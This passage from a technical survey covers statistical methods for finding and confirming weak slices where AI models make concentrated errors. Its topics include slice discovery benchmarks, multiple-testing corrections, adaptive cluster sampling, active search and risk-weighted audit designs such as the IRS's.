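The newest comparison, by Konforti and colleagues in 2026, uses datasets that each have two known weak slices, such as land birds photographed over water. Their own tool, which works only on models that predict from named concepts, scored between 78% and 100%. But they had made sure that the list of concepts included those that define the known slices, such as the background of the bird pictures. An auditor looking for an unknown failure region can't be sure that the list includes the concepts that define it.

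Hua, Jin and colleagues (*Discover, Explain, Improve*, 2023) tested Domino and their own tool on nine text classification datasets. They collected target sentences, which were misclassified and shared one feature, such as a negation, and mixed them with randomly chosen sentences. On average, their tool put 59% of the target sentences into weak slices and Domino put 54%. But only about 19% of the sentences in those slices were targets, so a person reading them would have had trouble spotting the common feature.

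Hua and colleagues also used the slices to predict errors in new, unlabelled text. Depending on the language model, 51% to 63% of the sentences their tool flagged were errors. Among the same number of sentences with the lowest model confidence, 47% to 51% were errors. Domino, an established slice discovery tool, did no better than model confidence, as 38% to 51% of the sentences it flagged were errors. Hua and colleagues recommend fitting their tool to a labelled set at least twice as large as the set it will be used on, which is more labelling than most audits can do.

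All these tests are easier than an audit in which nobody knows where the errors are, because the tools had plenty of labels and mostly looked for slices that matched recorded attributes. Yu and colleagues point out that a benchmark built this way ignores any pattern missing from the records. Zhang and colleagues note that most benchmarks cover only classifying whole images, often with simplified misleading cues, and they built one for detecting and outlining objects. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that their tool could give a false sense of security and advise using it alongside ordinary tests on representative data.

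### What people conclude from a slice

After a tool finds a real weakness, a person has to describe it correctly before anyone can act on it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this step with fifteen computer science students in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They trained a model to recognise objects in photographs, without planting any weakness, and generated 40 slices with Domino and PlaneSpot. As a baseline, they added 20 sets of randomly chosen errors. Each student saw twelve sets of pictures, without knowing which method had produced them, and wrote down where the model seemed to fail.

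The researchers then looked for new pictures that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 points lower than on the object in general. They found enough pictures to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

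Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The study is small, but it is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, because the weaknesses were natural and the researchers checked the descriptions on new data. More than a third of the descriptions based on the random errors were right, so people can also find some weaknesses by reading unsorted errors.

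A description that fitted the slice well was no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures in a slice matched the student's description, 60% of the descriptions were right, compared with 61% for all slices from the two tools. Plumb and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose a model recognises 90% of pictures of zebras with people, and a tool that looks for errors returns only the other 10%. Every picture in the slice then shows a zebra with people and is an error, even though the model does well on such pictures in general.

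People also disagreed about what the slices showed. Three students described each slice from the two tools. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the slices, and each gave a different one for 30%. An auditor could use this disagreement by having several people describe each slice and testing all their descriptions. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has a person check earlier, during the search, whether selected texts belong to the slice.

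### Slices that appear by chance

Some discovered slices are false alarms. If an auditor tests 1,000 subgroups at the 5% level and none is really worse than the rest, about 50 will still look significantly worse. Even with 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 64%, and with 100 it is over 99% (*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, 2025).

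Modern searches can be far larger. *FailureAtlas* (2025) examined 439,467 combinations of concepts for one text-to-image model and reported 247,430 of them as weak slices. If the paper tested each combination at the 5% level, chance could produce about 22,000 false slices, but it couldn't account for most of those reported.

The slice with the highest error rate in the sample is the one most likely to mislead, because the search selects it for that high rate. Suppose 1,000 slices each contain 20 labelled outputs, and every slice has a true error rate of 1.4%. There is a 93% chance that at least one slice shows three or more errors, an apparent rate of at least 15%. If the auditor labels another 20 outputs from that slice, the most likely result is no errors.

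Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, observed the same effect in a real audit. They divided 115 questions from a benchmark of long documents into two halves and compared a language model's error rates on questions with and without various properties. In the first half, 20 of 34 properties made a difference of at least ten percentage points. The most convincing was the density of names in the text, with a 36-point difference, but this shrank to 5 points in the second half. SliceLine, Sagadeeva and Boehm's attribute search tool, also found a combination of properties with a 93% error rate in this benchmark, against about 51% overall. Repantis and colleagues did not test that combination on new data, but none of the single properties they tested held up.

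Real effects also tend to look smaller when they are measured again. In a test with a deliberately built-in difficulty, the model had to look up a code through either one table or three. It got 65% of the three-table questions wrong and 7.5% of the one-table questions, and the pattern held up in both halves. But across the six patterns that held up, the average difference fell from 46 points in the first half to 34 in the second. An auditor should therefore estimate a slice's error rate from new labels, even when the slice is clearly real.

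### How many fresh labels confirm a slice

The simplest remedy is to label new outputs from the suspected slice. The auditor writes down a rule for which outputs belong to the slice, then draws at random from the new outputs that fit the rule, whether or not they seem wrong. Random sampling avoids the zebra problem because the sample will include outputs that the system got right.

An auditor can confirm a slice with a very high error rate using only a few labels. Suppose the error rate elsewhere is 1%, and the auditor accepts a slice if at least one of two fresh labels shows an error. An ordinary slice passes this test 2% of the time, and one with an 80% error rate passes 96% of the time. A slice with a 3% error rate is much harder to confirm, because a slice with a 1% error rate often produces a few errors too. The auditor would need about 520 labels and would accept the slice if they showed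 ten or more errors.

The table gives the number of fresh labels needed to accept a weak slice at least about 95% of the time while keeping the chance of accepting any ordinary slice below 5%. The middle row shows the failure region from the running example after a tool has mixed it with 4,500 similar outputs that the system handles normally.

| True error rate in the slice | Labels if testing one slice | Labels per slice if testing fifty |
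|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 4 |
| 8.9% | about 70 | about 130 |
| 3% | about 520 | about 1,000 |

Testing fifty slices for an 80% error rate thus takes only 200 labels, half of the running example's budget. This holds whether the tool searched 1,000 subgroups or a million to find those fifty, because the fresh labels weren't used in the search. But two or four labels show only that a slice is worse than average. Measuring its error rate takes more, and even 16 errors in 20 labels leave a 95% interval from 56% to 94%.

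It is usually better to check a slice by labeling new examples from it than by setting aside half of the original sample. In the running example, 2,000 uniform labels contain about eight errors from the failure region. If the auditor searches half of the labels and checks the results on the other half, the search set contains only about four of those errors. In small audits where Repantis and colleagues split 115 to 160 questions in two, their procedure confirmed a lone effect of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. The effect had to be 36 to 47 points for the procedure to confirm it 80% of the time.

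### Correcting for the number of tests

An auditor who can't get new labels can require stronger evidence from the existing ones. The strictest common rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of subgroups tested. With 1,000 subgroups, a slice needs a p-value (the chance of a result at least as extreme if the slice were ordinary) of 0.00005 or less. A severe failure region can easily meet that standard. If the ordinary error rate is 1%, three errors among five labelled outputs have a p-value of about 0.00001.

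Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a milder correction in 1995, which limits the average share of false slices among those reported. The auditor ranks the m subgroups by p-value, smallest first, and finds the largest k for which

the k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k / m) × the chosen limit

and reports the first k subgroups. With 1,000 subgroups and a limit of 10%, reporting ten slices requires the tenth p-value to be 0.001 or less. If no subgroup is really worse, every report is false, so the limit then applies to the chance of reporting anything at all, as *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out.

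*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proves that this correction works for groups that don't overlap, provided that none is too small and the auditor already knows the error rate to compare them with. Slices often overlap, which makes the guarantee less certain. Repantis and colleagues tested the correction by shuffling a model's errors at random, so that any pattern it found was false. With a 10% limit, it reported a false pattern in 5% to 7% of audits. Also requiring a difference of at least ten points in held-out data reduced this to about 1.5%.

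Both corrections also need a list of subgroups fixed before the search. Domino and similar tools form their groups based on observed errors, so there is no definite number of tests to correct for. Testing those groups on fresh labels is safer.

### Bounds that hold for many groups at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate a margin of error for every group so that, with 95% confidence, all the margins are wide enough at once. The auditor can therefore pick the worst group after seeing the results and still trust its margin.

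They calculate the margins with a bootstrap. In each resample of the labelled data, the auditor notes how far each group's error rate moves from its original value. Only the largest movement in each round counts, after an adjustment for group size. The level that this largest movement stays below in 95% of rounds gives a number t, and in the version that Cherian and Candès recommend

margin = t × σ × max(share, cutoff)^1.5 / share²

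where σ is the standard deviation of the loss over all the data, and share is the group's share of the sample. For groups above the cutoff, the margin grows only with one over the square root of the share, as in an ordinary confidence interval. Below it, the margin widens much faster. In their example the cutoff is 1%, so a region with a mass of 0.5% gets a margin 2.8 times as wide as the ordinary rule would give.

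In that example, a method predicts a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Cherian and Candès checked it on 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input. They could state with 95% confidence that the range contains the true value at least 80.2% of the time on every interval of length one, and at least 83.0% on every interval of length two. The input runs from 0 to 5, so these are large groups.

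They call such a statement certification, and distinguish it from flagging, which picks out groups that do badly. For flagging, they limit only the share of flags that are false, because wrongly flagging a group usually does less harm than wrongly certifying one. They flagged groups this way in an audit of COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age, they looked for groups with false positive rates at least five percentage points above the average.

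Neither certification nor flagging makes up for a shortage of labels. In the running example, the 400 uniform labels include about two outputs from the failure region, too few for a valid margin to be narrow.

### Why no fast search is certain to succeed

The bounds require a calculation for every group, which becomes impossible when attributes combine freely. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows why the combinations matter, using a classifier that approves only black men and white women in a population divided evenly by race and gender. The classifier looks fair on each attribute because it approves half of all men, half of all women, half of black people and half of white people, but it rejects every black woman.

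With 30 yes-or-no attributes, a subgroup can require, exclude or ignore each attribute, so there are 3^30, or about 200 trillion, possible subgroups. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, implies that estimating every subgroup's contribution to the overall error rate takes only about ten times as many labels as estimating one contribution to the same precision. The main obstacle is therefore computation, although measuring a tiny subgroup's contribution still takes many labels because the contribution is so small.

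Kearns and colleagues proved that this obstacle is fundamental by showing that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. In agnostic learning, a program has to find a good predictive rule from a given class even when no rule in the class fits the data perfectly. In the weak version, the program only has to beat guessing whenever some rule in the class does so by a large enough margin.

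Suppose a program must predict which outputs are wrong. If outputs about medicine in Spanish are wrong unusually often, the rule "medicine and Spanish" predicts errors better than guessing. Conversely, a rule that predicts errors better than guessing picks out a subgroup with an unusual error rate. A method for finding such subgroups can therefore also find such rules, and vice versa.

Computer scientists have strong evidence that agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even for simple classes such as combinations of attributes. An auditor should therefore not expect a fast method that always finds the weak subgroup. SliceLine's pruning saves time on many datasets, but it isn't guaranteed to do so on all of them.

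The same equivalence is also a reason for optimism, because machine learning methods often work on problems that are hard in the worst case. The equivalence holds for each distribution of data separately, so a learning method that can predict the errors in a particular dataset can also audit it. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression this way on data about crime in American communities. They searched the subgroups that a weighted sum of 18 attributes can define, found unfair treatment, and trained models that reduced it.

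An auditor can do much the same by training a model to predict which outputs are wrong and checking where it predicts the most errors. Fresh labels can easily confirm a slice found this way, but finding none is weak evidence that none exists, because another method might have found one. For example, a decision tree that splits on one attribute at a time would have no basis for splitting on race or gender in the approval example, since neither makes any difference alone.

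The auditor also has to limit which subgroups count. Kearns and colleagues note that any imperfect classifier does badly on the set of inputs it gets wrong. If every possible set counted as a subgroup, every audit would find one with a 100% error rate.

### Worst-case subpopulations

Some measures avoid naming the subgroup and ask only how bad a subgroup of a given size could be. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) considers all subpopulations, defined by chosen attributes, whose mass is at least α. For each input, the auditor estimates the expected loss from those attributes. The worst subpopulation of mass α consists of the inputs with the highest expected losses, so

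worst-case loss at mass α = average expected loss over the worst share α of the pool

If the attributes identify the failure region in the running example perfectly, the worst-case error rate is 80% for subpopulations with a mass of 0.5%, about 40% at 1%, and about 5% at 10%. For the whole pool, it equals the average error rate, 1.4%. The auditor can also start from the highest acceptable error rate. If that is 5%, every subpopulation with a mass above about 9.9% is acceptable. The paper calls this mass threshold a certificate of robustness, and a smaller one is better.

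The auditor doesn't have to name the region to use the measure, but still has to detect it, because the certificate depends on the estimated losses. If the auditor's 400 labels don't reveal the region, or the chosen attributes don't separate it from other inputs, the estimated loss will be close to 1% everywhere and even very small subpopulations will appear safe.

A cruder bound needs no such estimate. A group can't contain more errors than the whole pool does, so

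error rate in any group ≤ average error rate / mass of the group

If 400 uniform labels show no errors, the rule of three limits the average error rate to 0.75%, so a group with a mass of 10% can have an error rate of at most 7.5%. For a group with a mass of 0.5%, the same calculation gives a limit of 150%, which rules out nothing. In the running example, more labels would never make this limit useful at that mass, because the true average error rate is 1.4%, which is more than 0.5%.

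## Searching outward from the first errors found

The designs described so far either fix in advance which outputs to label or adjust the choice to make the estimate more precise. An auditor who finds an error can test more directly whether it belongs to a failure region by checking similar outputs.

### Adaptive cluster sampling

Ecologists who count rare animals have the same problem. Most sites they visit have none, but a site with one animal often has others nearby. Thompson (1989), in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, set out a design for such populations:

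1. Draw an initial sample uniformly at random.
2. Whenever a sampled unit meets a chosen condition, such as containing at least one animal, add all its neighbours to the sample.
3. Treat the neighbours in the same way, and stop when none of the newly added units meets the condition.

Thompson illustrates this with a map of 400 squares, on which an initial sample of ten grows to 45. Neighbours can also be defined by something other than location. In a study of a sexually transmitted disease, an infected person's neighbours could be their partners. In an AI audit, a wrong answer's neighbours could be outputs with similar embeddings, or answers that relied on the same source document.

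In the running example, 400 uniform labels turn up about 5.6 errors, 1.6 of them from the failure region. Checking the 20 nearest neighbours of each error takes about 110 more labels. If the similarity measure is good enough that all the neighbours of a region error lie in the region, about 16 of the 20 will be wrong. A background error has an 82% chance of having no wrong neighbours, so the region is easy to see. Following up each error collects five region errors whenever the first 400 labels include at least one, which happens in 80% of audits. With 510 uniform labels, the auditor would have only about a 6% chance of collecting five.

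The other 20% of audits gain nothing, because all their follow-up labels, about 80 on average, go to the neighbours of background errors. Nothing guides the search until the first hit, and even the best way of spreading out the initial labels can at most halve the average wait for that hit.

The neighbours also provide a fair test, because the auditor chooses them for their similarity before knowing whether they are wrong. In an ordinary part of the pool, three or more errors among 20 neighbours would occur about once in a thousand tries. The neighbours' labels can therefore confirm that the AI makes errors unusually often in that neighbourhood, but any description the auditor writes after reading them still needs a separate sample to confirm it.

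An auditor with only 400 labels in total has to start with a smaller sample. The table shows what the auditor loses by doing this. The sizes are averages, since the amount of follow-up depends on how many errors the auditor finds.

| Use of the 400 labels | Detection | Five or more errors from the region |
|---|---|---|
| 400 uniform | 80% | 2.4% |
| 313 uniform, then 20 neighbours of each error, all in the region if the error is | 71% | 71% |
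| 354 uniform, then 5 neighbours of each error, and 15 more if at least two are wrong | 76% | 75% |
| 313 uniform, then 20 neighbours, a tenth of them in the region | 75% | 32% |
| 313 uniform, then 20 neighbours, none of them in the region | 71% | 0.9% |

The fourth row corresponds to an embedding that places the region's 500 outputs among 4,500 similar ones. Even this poor measure of similarity makes localisation more than ten times as likely as uniform sampling does. A useless measure lowers the chance of detection by about nine percentage points, and few other methods offer a comparable gain for so small a loss when the region's location is unknown.

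Thompson's full rule continues until the search finds no new errors. Around a background error it soon stops, because 20 neighbours contain only 0.2 further errors on average. Inside the region it would continue until the auditor had labelled nearly all 500 outputs, more than the original budget. One round is enough to locate the region, so the auditor should set a limit. A later variant, *Adaptive rectangular sampling*, controls the final sample size.

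### Correcting the estimate

After one round of follow-up, the running example has about 32 errors among 510 labels. The raw error rate of 6% is more than four times the true rate, so it needs correcting, as in any tilted audit.

Thompson gives two main corrections. Both use networks, which are groups of linked units that all meet the condition. The first correction replaces each value in the initial sample with the average over its network. When every verdict is right or wrong, a network of errors averages exactly 1, so the corrected estimate is simply the error rate among the initial labels. The second correction uses the size of each network:

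estimate = (1/size of the pool) × sum over the networks found of (errors in the network / chance of hitting it)

With complete follow-up, the region's 400 errors form one network, and the initial sample includes at least one of them 80% of the time. When it does, the network is counted as 400/0.8, or 500 errors, to make up for the audits that miss it entirely. The standard error falls from 0.59 points to about 0.54. But the audit has used about 900 labels, and labeling 900 uniformly sampled items would have lowered the standard error to 0.39.

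Thompson's examples show why the method does better in ecology. On one map, all the animals were in nine of the 400 squares, with between 1 and 86 in each. Adaptive sampling was 2.8 to 13.9 times as efficient as uniform sampling, depending on the size of the initial sample. On another map, Thompson recorded only whether each square contained anything, as an auditor records only right or wrong. The first correction could not beat uniform sampling on that map, and the second beat it only when the initial sample covered at least an eighth of the squares. An auditor with 400 labels for 100,000 outputs can cover at most 0.4% of them, far less than an eighth.

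The second correction also requires neighbour relationships to be mutual. Lists of the 20 nearest neighbours don't satisfy this, because an unusual output's nearest neighbours may have 20 others closer to them. The simplest solution is to estimate the error rate from the initial sample alone and use the follow-up labels only to locate errors. The rule of three then also remains valid for the initial labels.

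The initial sample can be stratified, as in *Stratified Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989). It can also be weighted, as in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling for Forest Inventories*, where large trees are more likely to enter it than small ones. An auditor can therefore use a risk score to choose which items to label first and still search outward from each error found.

Choosing the neighbours is harder. *Model-based Inference for Rare and Clustered Populations from Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (2020) notes that the method needs some prior knowledge of how the population is arranged. *Two-stage sequential sampling* (Salehi and Smith, 2005) introduces an adaptive design that doesn't require neighbours, and finds it more efficient than conventional sampling in nearly all cases. An auditor unsure which kind of similarity matters could divide the 20 follow-up labels among several, such as the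 same subject, similar wording and the same numbers. In the fruit-harvest problem, only looking for the same numbers would have worked.

### Searching for confident errors

An auditor has to find one error before searching for others like it, and a risk score based on confidence leads the auditor away from errors the model makes with high confidence. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find such errors. One classifier they tested flags web pages with hate speech, which fewer than 0.1% of pages contain, so that advertisers can avoid them. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of both hateful and harmless pages, a person has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it missed, and about 1,000 of those pages will be harmless ones that it wrongly flagged.

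Workers on an online marketplace submitted pages that they expected the classifier to get wrong. In the first version, they waited up to several hours for a verdict and couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The researchers then showed them the classifier's answer immediately, but most workers submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, which were easier to find. The final version had a separate task for hateful pages that the classifier had passed. It paid up to 50 cents per error, with higher payments when the classifier had been more confident.

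Errors made up 27% of the pages submitted for the hate speech task, compared with 9% of a random sample stratified by confidence. For a second classifier, which detects adult content, the figures were over 25%, compared with 16%. In a quarter of the errors workers found, the classifier had labeled the page harmless with 100% confidence.

The researchers also trained new models on the pages from each search. A model trained on pages the workers had found classified other pages they had found fairly well, which suggests that the errors formed coherent groups. It did poorly on errors from the stratified sample, and a model trained on the stratified sample's errors did poorly on the workers' pages, so the two methods found different kinds of error. But the workers could search the whole web, so the errors they found may be rare in the pool an auditor cares about. They could also find only the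 errors they thought to look for.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* has an algorithm choose the inputs and asks people only for labels. It considers outputs to which the model gave one particular answer with a confidence above a threshold, and groups them by their features and confidence. It then treats each group like a slot machine with an unknown payout, a set-up that statisticians call a multi-armed bandit. After drawing one label from each group, it always draws the next from the group with the highest value of

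average payoff so far + √(2 × log(total labels) / labels in the group)

The algorithm receives a reward of 1 for finding an error and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for each label. It also favours groups with few labels, so one clean result doesn't rule a group out. It gives recent results more weight than old ones because each error found leaves fewer in the group.

One test used the classifier that mistakes white dogs for cats after training on pictures in which every dog was black. The algorithm sampled often from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and rarely from a group of white cats, which the model classified correctly. It found more errors for the labelling effort than random sampling or checking the least confident outputs. According to the paper, the method works only if the errors are concentrated in parts of the data and the recorded features distinguish those parts. If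 the features can't distinguish them, no algorithm will do better than blind search.

The test also had a large labeling budget, a fifth of all the candidates, which would be up to 20,000 labels in the running example. With 400 labels and 100 groups, the second term in the formula is so large that the algorithm samples almost evenly. A group in which 40% of outputs are wrong would get only five or six labels, while other groups get four. An auditor with a small budget would do better to follow up each error directly. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) combines a bandit with human searchers.

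### Collecting as many errors as possible

These methods are a form of active search, which selects outputs to label so as to find as many errors as possible with a limited number of labels. The simplest rule is to label whichever output seems most likely to be wrong, given the labels so far. A rule that also accounts for future labels sometimes picks an output less likely to be wrong, because an error there would reveal a new group to search.

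In the running example, suppose an auditor labels at random until the first region error appears, then labels only the rest of the region. With 400 labels, this finds about 160 region errors on average, a hundred times as many as uniform sampling. But the auditor needs only about five errors to recognise the region, and most of the other labels would be more useful elsewhere.

Suppose the pool contains a second region of the same size and error rate. The search above never finds it as a separate region, because the first has 500 outputs, enough to use up all the remaining labels. An auditor who instead makes about 295 uniform draws and checks 20 neighbours of each error has a 48% chance of finding both regions. The number of errors found is therefore a poor measure of an audit's success. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns* suggests reducing the value of further errors of a kind once there are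 enough examples of it.

### Finding errors while estimating accuracy

Some designs for testing neural networks are meant to find many errors and still give an unbiased estimate. One is DeepEST, which Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo introduced in *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021). It draws one output at a time, uniformly at random 20% of the time, as in a defensive mixture, and otherwise using weights based on a risk score. Once the sample contains an output with a suspicious score, such as a confidence below 0.7, the weights favour other suspicious outputs. The estimator works like LURE, except that it gives every step equal weight.

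The researchers tested DeepEST on five image classifiers, labeling 200 images from a pool of 10,000. One classifier of handwritten digits made 95 errors in the whole pool. Uniform sampling found 1.9 of them on average, while DeepEST found 44.6 when guided by confidence. On the hardest task, where the classifier made 2,952 errors, uniform sampling found 57 and DeepEST found 131.

With larger budgets, the confidence version of DeepEST found few additional errors in the digit classifier. The classifier had made the remaining errors with high confidence, and DeepEST rarely drew high-confidence outputs. DeepEST adapts to the scores of the outputs it has drawn but not to their labels, so if one of its uniform draws finds a high-confidence error, it doesn't go on to check similar outputs. Adaptive cluster sampling does, which makes it useful when the region containing the errors is unknown.

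*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight designs on nine image classifiers. The table gives the average number of errors that five of the designs found with 200 labels. All except uniform sampling use the classifier's confidence.

| Design | Digits | Photographs, 10 classes | Photographs, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Strata with Neyman allocation | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
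| Importance weighting | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| Strata drawn in proportion to their total risk score | 69.5 | 108.9 | 141.5 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

DeepEST found 15% more errors than ordinary importance weighting on digits, but had no clear advantage on photographs. It also gave some of the worst estimates of accuracy, as did the design that draws whole strata by risk score. That design's estimates jumped whenever it found a confident error. Stratified sampling with Neyman allocation gave some of the best estimates, and importance weighting was the best compromise between finding errors and estimating accuracy.

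These classifiers made many more errors than the system in the running example, and neither study counted how many kinds of error the labels revealed. A design could therefore score well by finding eighty errors of the same kind, such as errors on ambiguous digits. More recent work on language models has not solved this problem. Liu and colleagues' stratified design is meant only for estimation, and they consider open-ended answers difficult because noise in the grading can obscure how accurate the estimate is.

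### Automated search for errors in language models

A search can be much larger if a computer writes and marks the tests. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, searched 28.8 million paragraphs of Wikipedia for facts that language models get wrong. Their method, stochastic error ascent, starts with 40 paragraphs chosen at random from 13 broad subjects. GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions about each paragraph, some of them rewordings of others, and the tested model answers them. If the model gets more than half of them wrong, the paragraph becomes a starting point for the next step. The method retrieves the 50 paragraphs most similar to each starting point, then tests the model on 40 chosen at random from all those retrieved. It drops any starting point that has led mostly to paragraphs the model handles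 well.

Song and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and early 2025, and compared their method, stochastic error ascent, with two others. The first, AutoBencher, builds difficult tests from Wikipedia pages on a given topic. With about 2,000 questions from each method, the models on average got 38% of the questions from stochastic error ascent wrong, compared with 30% of AutoBencher's, and each error cost a ninth as much to find. The second, Automated Capability Discovery, has a language model invent tasks from its own knowledge. Stochastic error ascent found 40.7 times as many errors as this method, at 1/599 of the cost per error. The result against AutoBencher is more informative, because the second comparison counts failed tasks for one method and whole paragraphs for the other.

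A run of 20,000 questions cost only about $29 to $77 per model because each paragraph contains the answers to its own questions. Five students checked 1,000 of the questions against the paragraphs and found every answer correct. An audit that needs a lawyer or a doctor to judge each output can't search on this scale.

The experiment also tested whether errors cluster. When Song and colleagues replaced the retrieved paragraphs with random ones, the overall error rate barely rose as the search went on, whereas with retrieval it rose steeply and then levelled off. Text similarity therefore helps predict which facts a model will get wrong, at least for encyclopaedic knowledge. This is encouraging for auditors who use embeddings to search near known errors, although it doesn't show that the errors in any particular region will be close together in the embedding space.

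The search depends on its first few paragraphs, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. A region that makes up 0.5% of the paragraphs has about an 18% chance of appearing among 40 uniform draws. The search may still reach it later from a neighbouring subject, but it makes no random draws after the first step, so it can miss a region far from the errors already found. Song and colleagues tried to widen the search by training a small model to predict errors, but the model was less than 70% accurate.

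Finding many errors didn't lead to precise descriptions of them either. A language model summarised what the errors had in common in phrases such as "Inaccurate Interpretation of Patterns and Trends". An auditor couldn't turn such a phrase into a rule for drawing a confirmation sample.

### Why the errors found don't give an error rate

The search favours paragraphs like those the models have already failed on, so the 38% does not estimate how often they are wrong about Wikipedia. Importance weighting could correct for this only if every paragraph had a known, nonzero chance of selection, but retrieving the 50 nearest paragraphs gives most of the others no chance. In *Beat the Machine*, nobody knows how likely a worker was to think of a particular page. Adaptive cluster sampling and DeepEST can still give unbiased estimates because they include random draws with known probabilities.

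Changes in the number of errors found can be misleading too. If a search finds half as many errors in a new version of a system, the developers may have fixed the regions the search covers while another region got worse. Nor does the rule of three apply to a long run of clean labels from such a search. To compare two versions, an auditor needs a uniform or properly weighted sample from each.

### Known evasion and random tax audits

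Tax authorities have to pursue known problems while also measuring the total amount of unreported tax. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, studied how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does this. Each year the IRS audits about 15,000 tax returns drawn by stratified random sampling to estimate how much tax people fail to report. It audits other returns when a risk score suggests that the taxpayers owe more. The random audits also reveal new kinds of evasion and provide the data for training the risk score. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers and neglect known evasion, and the IRS had been conducting fewer of them.

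Henderson and colleagues, a team that included IRS staff, used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one design could both find underpaid tax and estimate the average underpayment. Each method selected returns in rounds, updating its predictions after each round with the extra tax the audits had found on those returns. A greedy method, which always chose the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, found a lot of underpaid tax, but its model's estimate of the average underpayment for all taxpayers was substantially biased. Choosing even a small share of returns at random greatly reduced the bias but wasn't guaranteed to remove it, because the estimate still relied on the model's predictions.

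They then developed Adaptive Bin Sampling, which has such a guarantee. It can reserve some audits for the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. It groups the rest into strata by predicted risk, samples the riskier strata more often, and picks returns uniformly within each. It then weights every result by the return's chance of selection. The method found about as much money as the others, but its estimates varied more from one sample to the next. A single setting controls how strongly the sampling favours risky returns, so the tax authority can decide how much precision to give up for revenue.

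Another method favoured returns for which the model's predictions were uncertain, because those returns might hide large underpayments. It audited more people with high incomes, because the model's errors were larger for them, but it didn't find more money.

An AI auditor should return to random sampling sooner than a tax authority would. The IRS recovers money from every successful audit, so it can profit from pursuing the same kind of evasion hundreds of times, but an AI auditor learns little from the hundredth error with the same cause. Once the auditor has labelled twenty neighbours and knows what a region looks like, it is usually more useful to label a case drawn uniformly at random, which could reveal a region that nobody has found yet.
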